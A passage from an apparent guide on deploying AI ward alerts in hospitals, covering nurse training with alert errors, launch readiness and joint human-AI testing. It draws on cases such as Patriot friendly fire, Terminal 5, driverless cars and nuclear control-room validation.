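One practical objection is that hundreds of nurses may use the same alert, and most of them could not take part in its development, whereas a dog usually works with one handler or a few. A model can also change overnight with an update, unlike a dog. If developers train the model on the nurses' corrections, it may also learn their mistakes, and then tend to be wrong in the same cases as the people who are supposed to check it. Nurses who helped build a system may also be reluctant to report its faults.

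Responsibility is another difficulty. It seems fair to hold a handler responsible for a dog she helped to train and can call back, but less fair to hold a nurse responsible for software she can neither retrain nor switch off. Wood accepts that the analogy has limits and treats it as a starting point.

A small group of nurses could probably test each version of the alert during development, then write practice cases and teach the other nurses. People outside this group should also judge whether the alert is ready.

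### A sample two-hour session

The practice session below is an invented example. It uses the ward alert described earlier, which often misses deteriorating patients who have had no blood test in the past 24 hours. The cases are old patient records with names removed, and the trainers know what happened to each patient. The nurses have already read the instructions.

| Minutes | What the nurse does | What the alert does |
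|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Hears what the alert predicts, and that it will be wrong more often here than on the ward | Nothing yet |
| 10–25 | Assesses 6 patients | Switched off |
| 25–60 | Works through 10 patients, predicting the alert's output first and getting feedback after each | Right for 6, misses 2 deteriorating patients, sounds wrongly for 2 |
| 60–70 | Writes down when she would distrust the alert, and discusses it with the trainer | Nothing |
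| 70–105 | Takes a test on 20 new patients, without feedback | Right for 14, misses 3 deteriorating patients, sounds wrongly for 3 |
| 105–112 | Assesses 3 more patients after a sudden failure | Switched off without warning |
| 112–120 | Goes through her results | Nothing |

The first patient the AI misses should appear among the first three practice cases, and the last few should include several correct outputs. Two of the three patients missed in the test should have no recent blood results. The third should have complete results, so that a nurse who has only memorised the rule will get that case wrong. At least two patients should lack blood results but have a correct low score.

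During practice, the nurse decides before she sees the alert, because that makes her reasoning visible. In the test, the alert comes first, as it usually will on the ward.

To pass, she must act correctly on at least 12 of the 14 right outputs and at least 5 of the 6 wrong ones. She needs both because a nurse who always followed the alert would score 14 and 0, and one who always did the opposite would score 0 and 6. These pass marks are a starting point for a hospital to adjust, not an established standard. With only six wrong outputs, the result also depends partly on luck. A nurse who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail that part about one time in three, while one who catches only half would pass it about one time in nine. A hospital can therefore use the result to decide who needs more practice, but it isn't reliable enough to decide who should lose a job.

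The trainer also watches how the nurse works. The nurse may be relying on the alert too much if she accepts low scores without opening the record, changes a correct first decision to match a wrong output, or opens every screen but cannot say what the last blood pressure was. Signs that she relies on it too little include sticking to a wrong first decision when the alert was right, dismissing several good alerts after one false alarm, and repeating every check so thoroughly that she runs out of time.

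A nurse who knows that errors are common in the session will probably look harder than she would on the ward. Passing shows that she can recognise the errors, but not that she will look for them at the end of a long shift. The joint tests of staff and software before deployment should check that.

A nurse who relies too much on the alert should practise on more patients the alert missed, and one who relies on it too little should practise on more patients the alert caught but she missed. If most of the group fails on the same patient, the trainer should first check the instructions and the screen.

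## Preparing the organisation

A nurse who has passed every practice case with an AI alert can still be unable to help a patient if the doctor she calls has never heard of the alert, or if it starts giving wrong scores at night and nobody on duty is allowed to switch it off. Managers have to tell doctors about the alert and decide who may switch it off before launch, because staff can't negotiate this during an emergency.

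### Who controlled the Patriot batteries

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Its computer classifies targets using programmed criteria rather than machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

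On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered Patriot's electronic query, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They followed their rules of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

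After that, batteries kept their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could check again before the system fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten.

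Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and spent too little time on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that the Army's own inquiry criticised the training's reliance on "rote drills". Crews who were good at the routines believed they were ready for combat.

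Better training would not have corrected Patriot's design. Its criteria for recognising a missile were broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. Automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Its two mistakes amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of its eleven engagements.

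Management failures came earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the weakness and never tested whether they could. After the 1991 Gulf War, it used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Evaluators often labelled problems with human performance as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

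An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had been trained to trust the system.

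After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Authority to fire therefore has to rest with somebody who can use it in the time available. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide according to the British inquiry, or less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report, and either would have been too short to find out who was in charge.

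In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and his colleagues watched a unit prepare for a test of new Patriot software. The unit completed its training without meeting the performance objectives, and the test again produced friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003. Managers should therefore not treat completed training as proof that people are ready. Trainees later began learning how to question the system's classifications, and the Army developed a desktop course in decision-making, described in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. In 2017, Hawley still considered Patriot training too short.

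### Who could have postponed Terminal 5

At Heathrow's Terminal 5, the airport's owner, BAA, and British Airways (BA) shared the preparation. Building work overran its September 2007 deadline, according to Travel Weekly's *Heathrow Terminal 5 bosses quizzed over opening day chaos*. The opening date stayed at 27 March 2008, so the delay left BAA and BA less time for testing and staff familiarisation.

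The Register reports that the MPs who investigated the opening found the training programme inadequate for many workers. Building's *Select committee accuse BAA chief executive Colin Matthews of 'ignorance'* reports that BA's chief executive, Willie Walsh, said staff were disorientated. More time in the terminal would have helped them find their way around, but it would not have repaired the faulty baggage system or the 28 of 275 lifts that Building says were out of service on opening day. The trials that did take place led to improvements, but not enough for the terminal to open successfully.

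Managers failed by keeping the opening date when preparation had fallen behind. Walsh had discussed a delay, but FlightGlobal reports that BAA's chairman told MPs there had been no sign of problems that would have made his company postpone. This suggests that the two companies either had no agreed list of open faults or had not agreed which faults should stop the opening. Building reports that BAA's chief executive later admitted the companies had failed to work together effectively.

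A smaller launch helps only if the part that opens is ready. BA had intended to move all its flights at once, but Travel Weekly's *T5 opening should have been delayed, admits BA boss* reports that it moved only short-haul flights in March. Even that was too much. More than 500 flights were cancelled in the first days and 23,000 bags missed their departures, according to Travel Weekly's *Terminal 5 opening a 'national embarassment', say MPs*.

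Much of this evidence comes from executives who shared responsibility for the failure, and Walsh put much of the blame on BAA by emphasising the late building. The MPs criticised both companies. According to UK Parliament's summary, they attributed most of the problems to poor communication between BA and BAA or to BA's staff training and system testing. Nobody can say how many flight cancellations better training would have prevented.

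A hospital and its software supplier can get into the same position. They need one list of unresolved problems, a regular meeting to review it, and a named person who can postpone the launch. If installation runs a week late, the launch should move back a week by default. Anyone who wants to shorten the training instead should have to say which part staff can do without.

### Driverless vehicles and the people around them

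Firefighters have to deal with driverless cars even though they don't work for the companies that run them. Since 2018, California has required these companies to prepare an interaction plan for emergency services. The plan explains how to reach the company's remote staff, tell whether a car is driving itself, disengage the software and move the car off the road.

A written plan did not prevent trouble at a fire in January 2023. San Francisco officials told state regulators that firefighters could not keep a driverless car run by the company Cruise away from their hoses until they broke its front window. Training can teach a crew the quickest way to stop a car, but the car's failure to stay out of a fire scene was a design problem. Waymo, another operator, has reported training thousands of first responders. Like the Patriot unit's completed training events, that figure records training delivered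 and does not measure how well crews perform. A better test would be to time a crew as it stops and moves a car.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over was a failure of the software's design, but Cruise's managers also failed in their dealings with regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees who knew about the dragging met regulators the next day and relied on a video to show it instead of telling them about it plainly. A poor internet connection interfered with the playback. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Whoever reports a serious error to a regulator should therefore describe it in words and check that the regulator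 has understood.

A different kind of failure occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and some cars stood still in junctions. A team large enough for an ordinary day may be far too small when one fault affects every car, and training staff to answer faster would only partly help.

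California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, sets further duties from 1 July 2026. A company has to keep an emergency telephone line and fit its cars with a two-way voice link. If officials tell it to clear an area, it must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This duty is especially useful for preparation because a company can use a drill to test whether it meets the limit. Police can also send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

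Mines have mixed driverless vehicles with people for longer. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) examined 53 summaries of incidents involving driverless trucks in Western Australia. In 18, somebody drove another vehicle into a truck's intended path, and seven of these ended in a collision with the truck.

One collision in 2014 combined all three kinds of failure. A driverless truck following a new turning loop turned into the path of a water cart. In a management failure, planners had released the loop in the control system without anyone marking the junction on the ground or telling drivers what it was for. The water cart had a screen showing the truck's path, but its driver wasn't fully aware of where the truck would go. Better training or a better display might have changed that. The truck detected the cart, but at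 about 40 km/h it could not stop in time.

These summaries describe only what went wrong. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also cite an analysis of one mine where haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks.

### Seven tasks to finish before launch

The table gives, in order, the tasks for a hospital introducing a ward alert. The last column lists evidence a manager could ask to see. The time limits are suggestions.

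| Task | What the hospital settles | Evidence that it has been done |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority | Who may overrule one alert, and who may switch off the whole system at any hour | The person on duty switches off a test copy within five minutes, without asking permission |
| 2. Responsibility for errors | Who explains an error to the patient, who corrects the cause, and who accepted the known risks | A signed list of names, and a record of staff working through one invented error |
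| 3. Staffing | Who answers alerts, and who reviews wrong and missed ones | A rota that covers nights, leave and the busiest hour |
| 4. Outages | How staff find deteriorating patients without the alert | Each shift has worked from the paper procedure |
| 5. Reporting | Where a nurse reports a suspected fault, who must reply, and who tells the regulator | A test report sent at night gets a reply within the agreed time |
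| 6. Supervisors' training | Which decisions supervisors will have to make | Each supervisor has decided in an exercise whether to stop the alert |
| 7. Supplier's duties | Notice of changes, help with faults, access to records, and training | A signed contract, and a successful night call to the supplier's emergency line |

An organisation should decide who can overrule the system or switch it off before drawing up the rota, because the rota has to include someone with that authority. On a ward, every nurse should be able to overrule a single alert. The charge nurse on each shift could be allowed to switch off the system, since hiding a faulty alert for an hour usually does less harm than leaving it on while she looks for a manager. A doctor and a technician could both have to agree before it is switched back on. This rule would not suit ambulance dispatch, which has to keep running.

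The list of responsible people should separate a nurse's decisions from those made by people above her. She can be held responsible for ignoring a visibly ill patient, but whoever chose the alert's threshold should be responsible for that choice. If she expects blame whenever she overrules an alert that turns out to be right, she will learn to follow every alert. The list does not settle legal liability, which depends on the country, so the organisation needs a lawyer's advice on it.

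Managers often underestimate staffing. If a full-time nurse works 37.5 hours a week, and leave, sickness and training reduce that to about 30 on average, covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 30 = 5.6 nurses. If two people also review 20 doubtful cases a week, and each spends 15 minutes per case, they need another 10 hours between them. The hospital can only guess the number of alerts until it has counted them in a silent trial.

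The extra work may also fall on another department. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) describes a health advice chatbot, deployed in Britain's National Health Service in 2018, that increased unnecessary use of emergency services. The paper lists failing to evaluate the whole healthcare system among the known problems of introducing AI, as well as failing to tell users what to do if they encounter an error. The manager who plans the rota should therefore ask the doctors, laboratory and emergency department how many extra calls they can take.

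Supervisors need the same practice as nurses with the alert's errors, plus practice in the decisions only they make. The Patriot director needed to know what his order would do in each mode. A ward manager similarly needs to know whether switching off the alert stops it on one ward or on all of them. She should also practise responding to a nurse who reports a fault that turns out not to exist, because a scornful answer may stop the next nurse from reporting a real one.

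Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend that buyers of mining automation require a plan from the supplier covering staffing, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and health. They also recommend renewed training and assessment whenever the system changes. A hospital's contract could require four weeks' notice of any change to the model, a copy for staff to practise on and a list of known errors. Suppliers can also provide some of the training. According to CIM Magazine, SMS Equipment, which sells driverless mining trucks in Canada, moved training for operators, supervisors and trainers from working mines to a virtual control room because beginners were disrupting production. The company says trainees now spend 40% less time at this stage, after which they work under a qualified controller, but this figure doesn't measure how well they learned.

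### A training calendar

Suppose the hospital has 120 staff to train, and each needs six hours in a simulator that holds four people. Those hours could consist of the two-hour practice session described earlier and four hours of team scenarios.

120 staff × 6 hours ÷ 4 places = 180 simulator hours

Running 12 hours a day, with two groups of four, the course takes 15 days, or three working weeks. The wards also lose 720 hours of work, or 60 twelve-hour shifts, which somebody else has to cover. This assumes that every place is full. If one in ten stays empty because people are ill or the ward can't release them, the hospital needs 34 sessions instead of 30, and the course takes 17 days.

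Suppose the supplier changes the alert at the end of day 10, when 80 people have finished. Trainers close the simulator for two days to update the cases. The remaining 40 staff can take the revised course, but the first 80 need to learn what has changed. A 90-minute update for them takes 80 × 1.5 ÷ 4 = 30 hours, or two and a half days. If the change is so large that they have to repeat the whole course, the retraining takes 120 hours, or ten days. If the same change had come at the end of day 2, only 16 people would have needed the update, which would have taken six hours.

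This favours training late, but the hospital still needs spare time in case people fall ill or fail and need a second attempt. In this example, it trains 40 people a week for three weeks and keeps the fourth week free for problems.

A launch that slips causes forgetting, as it did among London's ambulance dispatchers. Suppose that each week 5% of the people who can still do the task lose the ability. This rate is invented, and real rates depend on the task and on how much people practise. If launch comes at the end of week 4, the three groups have gone three, two and one weeks without practice, and the expected number still competent is:

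40 × (0.95³ + 0.95² + 0.95) ≈ 108

If launch slips by eight weeks, the number of people who still remember their training falls to 108 × 0.95⁸, or about 72. The hospital can't tell which 48 have forgotten without testing them, so it may be simplest to give all 120 a 90-minute refresher. That takes 45 simulator hours, a little under four days.

| Situation | Simulator hours | Working days needed |
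|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 180 | 15 |
| One place in ten is empty | 204 | 17 |
| Design changes after day 10, short update | 210 | 20, including 2 closed |
| Design changes after day 10, full repeat | 300 | 27, including 2 closed |
| Launch slips by eight weeks, refresher for all | 225 | 19 |

A hospital can replace the invented rate with its own by retesting 20 people one month after their course. When it first draws up the calendar, it should also reserve simulator days just before launch, because it may not be able to get nurses released at short notice. If a fixed launch date and a late installation leave only ten days for the course, 40 people will be untrained on the first morning. The hospital could then turn on the alert only on wards where everyone has finished the course, provided those wards can run it without help from the others.

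### Rehearsing a failure across departments

A rehearsal shows whether the seven tasks work together. It should involve everyone who would help respond to a real failure. For a ward alert, that means nurses, doctors, the laboratory, the IT department, the switchboard, the duty manager and the supplier. Exercises for a whole sector or country, such as those for frontier AI models, need different participants.

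Two organisers write the scenario and keep its details to themselves. They can talk it through with the heads of department, which takes an hour and usually reveals missing telephone numbers, or run it live with invented patients in a practice copy of the records system. Nurses who take part in the live version need colleagues to look after their real patients. Every call begins with the word "exercise", and anybody can stop the rehearsal with an agreed phrase.

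The organisers should begin with an unannounced failure so that they can learn how long staff on the ward take to notice that the alert is down. A good time is just before a change of shift. The timeline below is invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19:00 | The organisers stop the scores from updating but leave the old ones on the screen |
| 19:35 | A nurse notices that a score hasn't changed despite new blood results |
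| 19:50 | She reaches the computer department, which has no authority to switch off the alert |
| 20:10 | The duty manager orders the switch-off |
| 20:30 | The last of three wards hears about it |
| 21:15 | Nurses finish examining the patients whom the alert had been monitoring |
| 22:00 | Technicians restore the alert, and staff compare its new scores with their paper list |

Staff took 35 minutes to notice the fault, 35 more to get a decision, 20 to tell everyone and 45 to examine the patients. Each delay needs a different remedy. Showing the time of the last update on the screen would help staff notice sooner. Giving the charge nurse authority to switch off the alert would remove most of the wait for a decision. More training might shorten the examinations, but it would do little about the other delays.

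Rehearsing a wrong output is harder, because the system appears to work and the evidence is spread across departments. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, and the software interprets the new numbers as much healthier than they are. The laboratory knows about the change, the nurse sees a sick patient with a low risk score, and the technicians see no system errors, so none of them can explain the problem without talking to the others. CHARTwatch's developers dealt with a similar change when their hospital adopted a new troponin test.

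Staff have already acted on wrong scores by the time the alert is switched off, so somebody has to find out when the change began, list every patient scored since then and arrange for a nurse to examine those still on the wards. The organisers can check the list against the invented records and count the patients missing from it.

For each rehearsal, an observer in every department should record:

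- when each person noticed a problem, and what made them notice
- what they thought was wrong at the time
- whom they called, how long it took to get an answer and what they were told
- who made each decision, and whether that person had the authority
- which instructions they could not follow, and why
- how many patients went unmonitored or received a wrong score, and for how long

Everyone writes down their own account before the discussion, because people tend to adjust their memories once they hear what was really happening. The group then gives each problem an owner and a deadline. Once the owner has fixed the problem, the group repeats the part that failed. The repeat should involve a different shift, because the day team may rely on a technician whom the night team doesn't know to call.

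## Testing people and AI together before deployment

Suppose developers find that a ward alert is correct for 95% of patients, and trainers find that nurses working without it are correct for 80%. A manager who sees both results might expect the nurses and the alert to catch each other's mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, and nurses always chose the right answer when they and the alert disagreed, the ward would be wrong only when both were, for 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of patients.

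When nurses disagree with the alert, they don't know which of the two is right. The joint result depends on what they do next, which neither test measured. A wrong score can also mislead a nurse who would have judged the patient correctly by herself, so she may no longer be right 80% of the time with the alert.

Parts that work separately can mislead people in combination, as O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues describe in *Integrated System Validation* (1997), a report for the NRC. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and drained water from the reactor's cooling system. As the pressure fell, steam formed in the reactor vessel and pushed water into a tank called the pressuriser, whose gauge showed a high level. The operators interpreted the gauge using an emergency procedure written for the accidents that designers had expected, and concluded that the system held too much water when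 the reactor had too little. Testing the gauge would not have exposed the problem, because the level it showed was correct. O'Hara and colleagues argue that a complex system's performance emerges from how its parts interact, so proving each part reliable is not enough.

### What an average hides

The following numbers are invented. Nurses alone are right 80% of the time. With the alert, they are right 95% of the time when its output is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong. If the alert is right in a proportion *p* of cases, then:

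joint accuracy = 0.95*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)

This exceeds 0.80 only if *p* is greater than 0.55 ÷ 0.70, or about 79%. With a less accurate alert, the nurses would do better on their own.

| Alert's accuracy | Nurses' accuracy with the alert | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74.0% | −6.0 points |
| 79% | 80.3% | +0.3 points |
| 90% | 88.0% | +8.0 points |
| 95% | 91.5% | +11.5 points |
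| 99% | 94.3% | +14.3 points |

A hospital would probably be pleased if nurses using a 95% accurate alert were right about 91.5% of patients. Among 2,000 patients, the nurses' mistakes fall from 400 without the alert to 170 with it. But 75 of those 170 mistakes concern the 100 patients about whom the alert is wrong. If nurses alone would have been right about 80 of these 100, they are now right about only 25. This drop has little effect on average accuracy because it involves so few patients.

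The alert alone would have made 100 mistakes. The nurses corrected 25 of them but added 95 by overriding correct outputs. A hospital can't treat having a nurse check every output as evidence of safety until it has measured how well the checking works.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Among the 2,000 patients, the alert prevents 285 mistakes when it is right and causes 55 when it is wrong. The hospital is worse off with the alert if each mistake it causes does more than about five times as much harm as each one it prevents. This could happen if the alert mostly prevents unnecessary calls to doctors but causes nurses to miss real emergencies.

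The alert will also be more accurate for some patients than for others. In the practice cases, the imaginary alert was wrong for one in three patients without recent blood results. If nurses respond to right and wrong outputs as they do here, their accuracy for those patients would be about 72%, compared with 80% if they worked alone. Their accuracy across the whole ward would still be above 90%.

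This assumes that nurses alone are equally accurate whether the alert is right or wrong. Patients the alert gets wrong may be easy for nurses, in which case a wrong output does even more damage, or they may be just as hard for nurses. Only testing nurses on the same patients without the alert can show which is true.

### An experiment with misleading predictions

In 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* that measured this kind of collapse. Woods had earlier studied free flight with Dekker. The three describe their results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), and *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) adds some details.

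The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each assessed ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. For every case they saw a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age. The AI's contribution varied:

- no help
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
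- annotations that marked data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies high and other patients low. Compared with working without the AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

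A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers compared how well people, with and without the AI, told emergencies from other cases. Suppose nurses without the AI gave emergencies an average concern rating of 8 and other patients a 4, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would mean that nurses worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

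The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily alone. When a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, participants mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have given a much more hopeful picture, because neither did better in every case, which would have seemed a good basis for teamwork.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. According to Rayo, the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Annotations alone helped less when the AI was right and did less harm when it was wrong. A supplier who offers explanations as a safeguard should therefore have to show that the explanations change what people do. A hospital could also test a version of the screen without the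 bar, and might accept the smaller benefit in return for less harm when the AI is wrong.

Further analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell whether a prediction was right. The researchers concluded that the AI had changed how participants assessed patients, and that participants had neither stopped trying nor deliberately left the decision to the AI. If so, telling nurses to concentrate harder would not help much. This explanation is less certain than the fall in performance, because ratings of concern are only indirect evidence of how people think.

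The experiment had 462 participants, far more than the laboratory's usual 20 to 30, but only 12 were licensed nurses, too few for a reliable estimate of nurses alone. Ten patients per person is also a small sample of the errors an alert might make. Participants could not go to the bedside, as a ward nurse can, and they rated their concern instead of treating anyone. The largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, so they do not represent the average error, and the experiment does not establish how often such predictions would occur in a hospital. It varied the AI's support but not the participants' training, and practice with the AI's errors might have reduced these losses.

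The researchers derive three requirements for testing:

1. Test the AI together with people. In their view, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. (Experience did help in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, though not enough.)
2. Use a range of challenging cases in which the AI does well, struggles and fails, and consider the results for each separately.
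3. Do not rely on patching the faults that a test reveals. Every test misses some, and a patch can introduce new ones, so testers should find out how to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody expected.

The first two follow directly from the experiment. The third is a broader judgement, and a hospital could misread it as permission to leave known faults unfixed. If nurses miss deteriorating patients because the screen hides the age of a blood result, the supplier should fix the screen. The hospital should then repeat the test with other failures, including some the designers did not consider when they made the fix.

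### Joint Activity Testing

The experiment is an example of *Joint Activity Testing*, a method that Ohio State's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory (CSEL) has developed since 2020. Testers treat the people and the machine as one unit and make the work progressively harder to see where performance breaks down. They look for *brittleness*, which Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes as a collapse in critical scenarios. The opposite is *graceful extensibility*, the ability to adapt and keep working when events go beyond what the designers planned for.

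To test operators and AI together, the team chooses cases from the operators' real work and orders them by difficulty. It includes cases that the AI handles well, moderately and poorly. Operators work through the cases with different forms of support, and the team plots performance against difficulty. CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* lists a 2020 conference paper on predicting a system's performance from the shape of these plots. By 2021 the laboratory had applied the method in four fields, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*.

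The shape of the curve matters because two tools can have the same average and fail in very different ways. In this invented example, each figure is the percentage of patients nurses judged correctly.

| Cases | Nurses alone | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85 | 96 | 88 |
| Moderate | 81 | 93 | 84 |
| Hard | 77 | 90 | 78 |
| Misleading output | 73 | 41 | 70 |
| Average of the four | 79 | 80 | 80 |

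Tool A is better if misleading outputs are rare and someone else would catch the mistakes. Tool B is better suited to a ward where the nurse makes the last check. A manager who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer one tool over the other, or to buy either.

The method's inventors acknowledge that studying people and AI together requires considerable planning and expertise, and that it is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data. They were writing software and a simplified guide to make such tests possible earlier in development, when changes cost less.

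Someone also has to decide which cases are hard, and a case that is hard for a nurse may be easy for the AI. The testers choose how misleading the worst outputs are, so they partly determine how steep the collapse looks. A hospital cannot decide whether to launch from a steep curve alone, because the decision also depends on how often the hard cases occur and how much harm would follow. The people who invented the method also report most of its successes, and their university offers it for licensing. According to AI Frontiers, every joint activity test the inventors have run revealed significant vulnerabilities. AI tools may really be that risky, or a sufficiently hard test may find a vulnerability in anything, including a ward with no AI. Testing people without the tool helps to distinguish between these explanations.

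Few organisations do anything comparable. Morey and his colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and a widely used American risk framework both call for human oversight but do not examine how AI changes the overseer's decisions. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that can act with some independence, found 13 reports that met its criteria, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together in a live workflow.

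### How nuclear plants test the whole control room

The nuclear industry has a longer-established procedure called integrated system validation, which revealed that the AP1000 had too many alarms. In 2012, the NRC issued guidance on what it expects of utilities, building on work by O'Hara and colleagues.

First, the utility prepares the simulator. It has to include displays that no scenario requires, because a neighbouring display can affect how operators use the one they need. Information should arrive with the same delays as in the plant, and the noise and humidity should match too. The utility checks all of this before any crew arrives.

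Next the utility recruits the crews. They should resemble the people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, and vary in age, qualifications and experience. Instructors and engineers are poor substitutes. The utility plans for the smallest permitted shift as well as the usual and largest ones. It leaves out anyone who belongs to the design organisation or took part in earlier evaluations, and must not pick crews because they are known to be good.

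The crews then train until their performance no longer changes much from one attempt to the next, but they do not practise the test scenarios. Reed's *AP1000 Human Factors Engineering Integrated System Validation Plan* (2013) put one coordinator in charge of keeping those scenarios secret from the participants. The plan also combined observers from outside the project with insiders who knew the design well enough to spot behaviour outsiders would miss.

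A good set of scenarios covers normal operation, accidents and failures of the control room's own equipment, such as a loss of alarms or displays. O'Hara and colleagues also want situations designed to provoke errors, a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period, and some events that no detailed procedure covers. They warn testers against favouring scenarios that are familiar, easy to stage or likely to end well. Planners give each crew a similar mix in a different order. They balance the mix by hand because, with only a few crews, a random draw might give one crew most of the difficult scenarios.

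During each run, the testers record the state of the plant, how well operators carry out their main tasks, and how much effort they spend on secondary tasks such as finding the right screen. They also measure workload and *situation awareness*, which is how closely the operators' understanding matches the plant's actual condition. They look for *errors of omission*, where an operator leaves out a necessary action, and *errors of commission*, where an operator takes a wrong one.

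Every measure needs a criterion, and the utility has to explain where the criterion came from. The NRC recognises four bases for a criterion. The hospital examples in the last column are invented.

| Basis | The testers compare performance with | Example for a ward alert |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A figure from engineering analysis | A nurse reaches the patient within 15 minutes |
| Benchmark | One existing system already judged acceptable | The same ward without the alert |
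| Norm | Many earlier systems | Results from other hospitals' alerts |
| Expert judgement | A standard set by specialists | Senior nurses decide what a safe handover contains |

The utility also labels each measure in advance as *pass/fail* or *diagnostic*. A pass/fail measure determines whether the design is acceptable, and a diagnostic measure helps explain why crews did well or badly. If a crew keeps the reactor safe but spends ten minutes looking for a screen, the design might pass on safety while the search time points to a display that needs work.

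Before the real test, the utility runs a pilot with other participants to find faults in the test. Testers learn to follow a standard script because small hints can steer a crew. Participants can also bias the results if they want the design to succeed, try to please the testers, or work harder than usual because somebody is watching.

Afterwards, people who did not do the original analysis check it. The NRC wants a margin of error, since real performance may vary more than it did in the test. If two measures of the same thing disagree, such as an operator's questionnaire and an observer's rating, the analysts look for the reason. When performance misses a criterion, the utility records a human engineering discrepancy. It must resolve every discrepancy from a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. The utility considers how each discrepancy affects operators' tasks and plant safety,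 and whether several small problems add up to a large one.

The utility must also write down the test's limitations. One limitation is that crews in a simulator feel no pressure to keep producing electricity, so they may shut down a reactor more readily than they would at work. O'Hara and colleagues stress that no set of tests can prove that a design will always perform acceptably. A design that passes has withstood a serious challenge, but testers may still accept a bad design or reject a good one.

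Most of the nuclear testing procedure would work for AI. A hospital can recruit ordinary staff, keep the cases secret, set criteria early and have outsiders check the results. But nuclear scenarios concentrate on broken equipment and unusual plant conditions, whereas an AI system can give a wrong answer when nothing has broken, so the hospital has to collect wrong outputs and plan scenarios around them. Nuclear testers can also simply check whether a crew meets the criterion, because nobody can run a reactor without a control room. Nurses can work without AI alerts, so the hospital must also test whether they would do better that way.

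Training crews until they stop improving gives a fair test of the design, but on launch day most nurses will have had only a few hours with the alert. The hospital should also include recently trained staff in the test and report their results separately.

### A joint test for a ward alert

In this hypothetical plan, 30 nurses each assess 24 patients using old records with the names removed. The nurses include night staff and newcomers, but none who helped develop the alert. A ward doctor takes their calls, because a doctor will be part of the team that treats patients.

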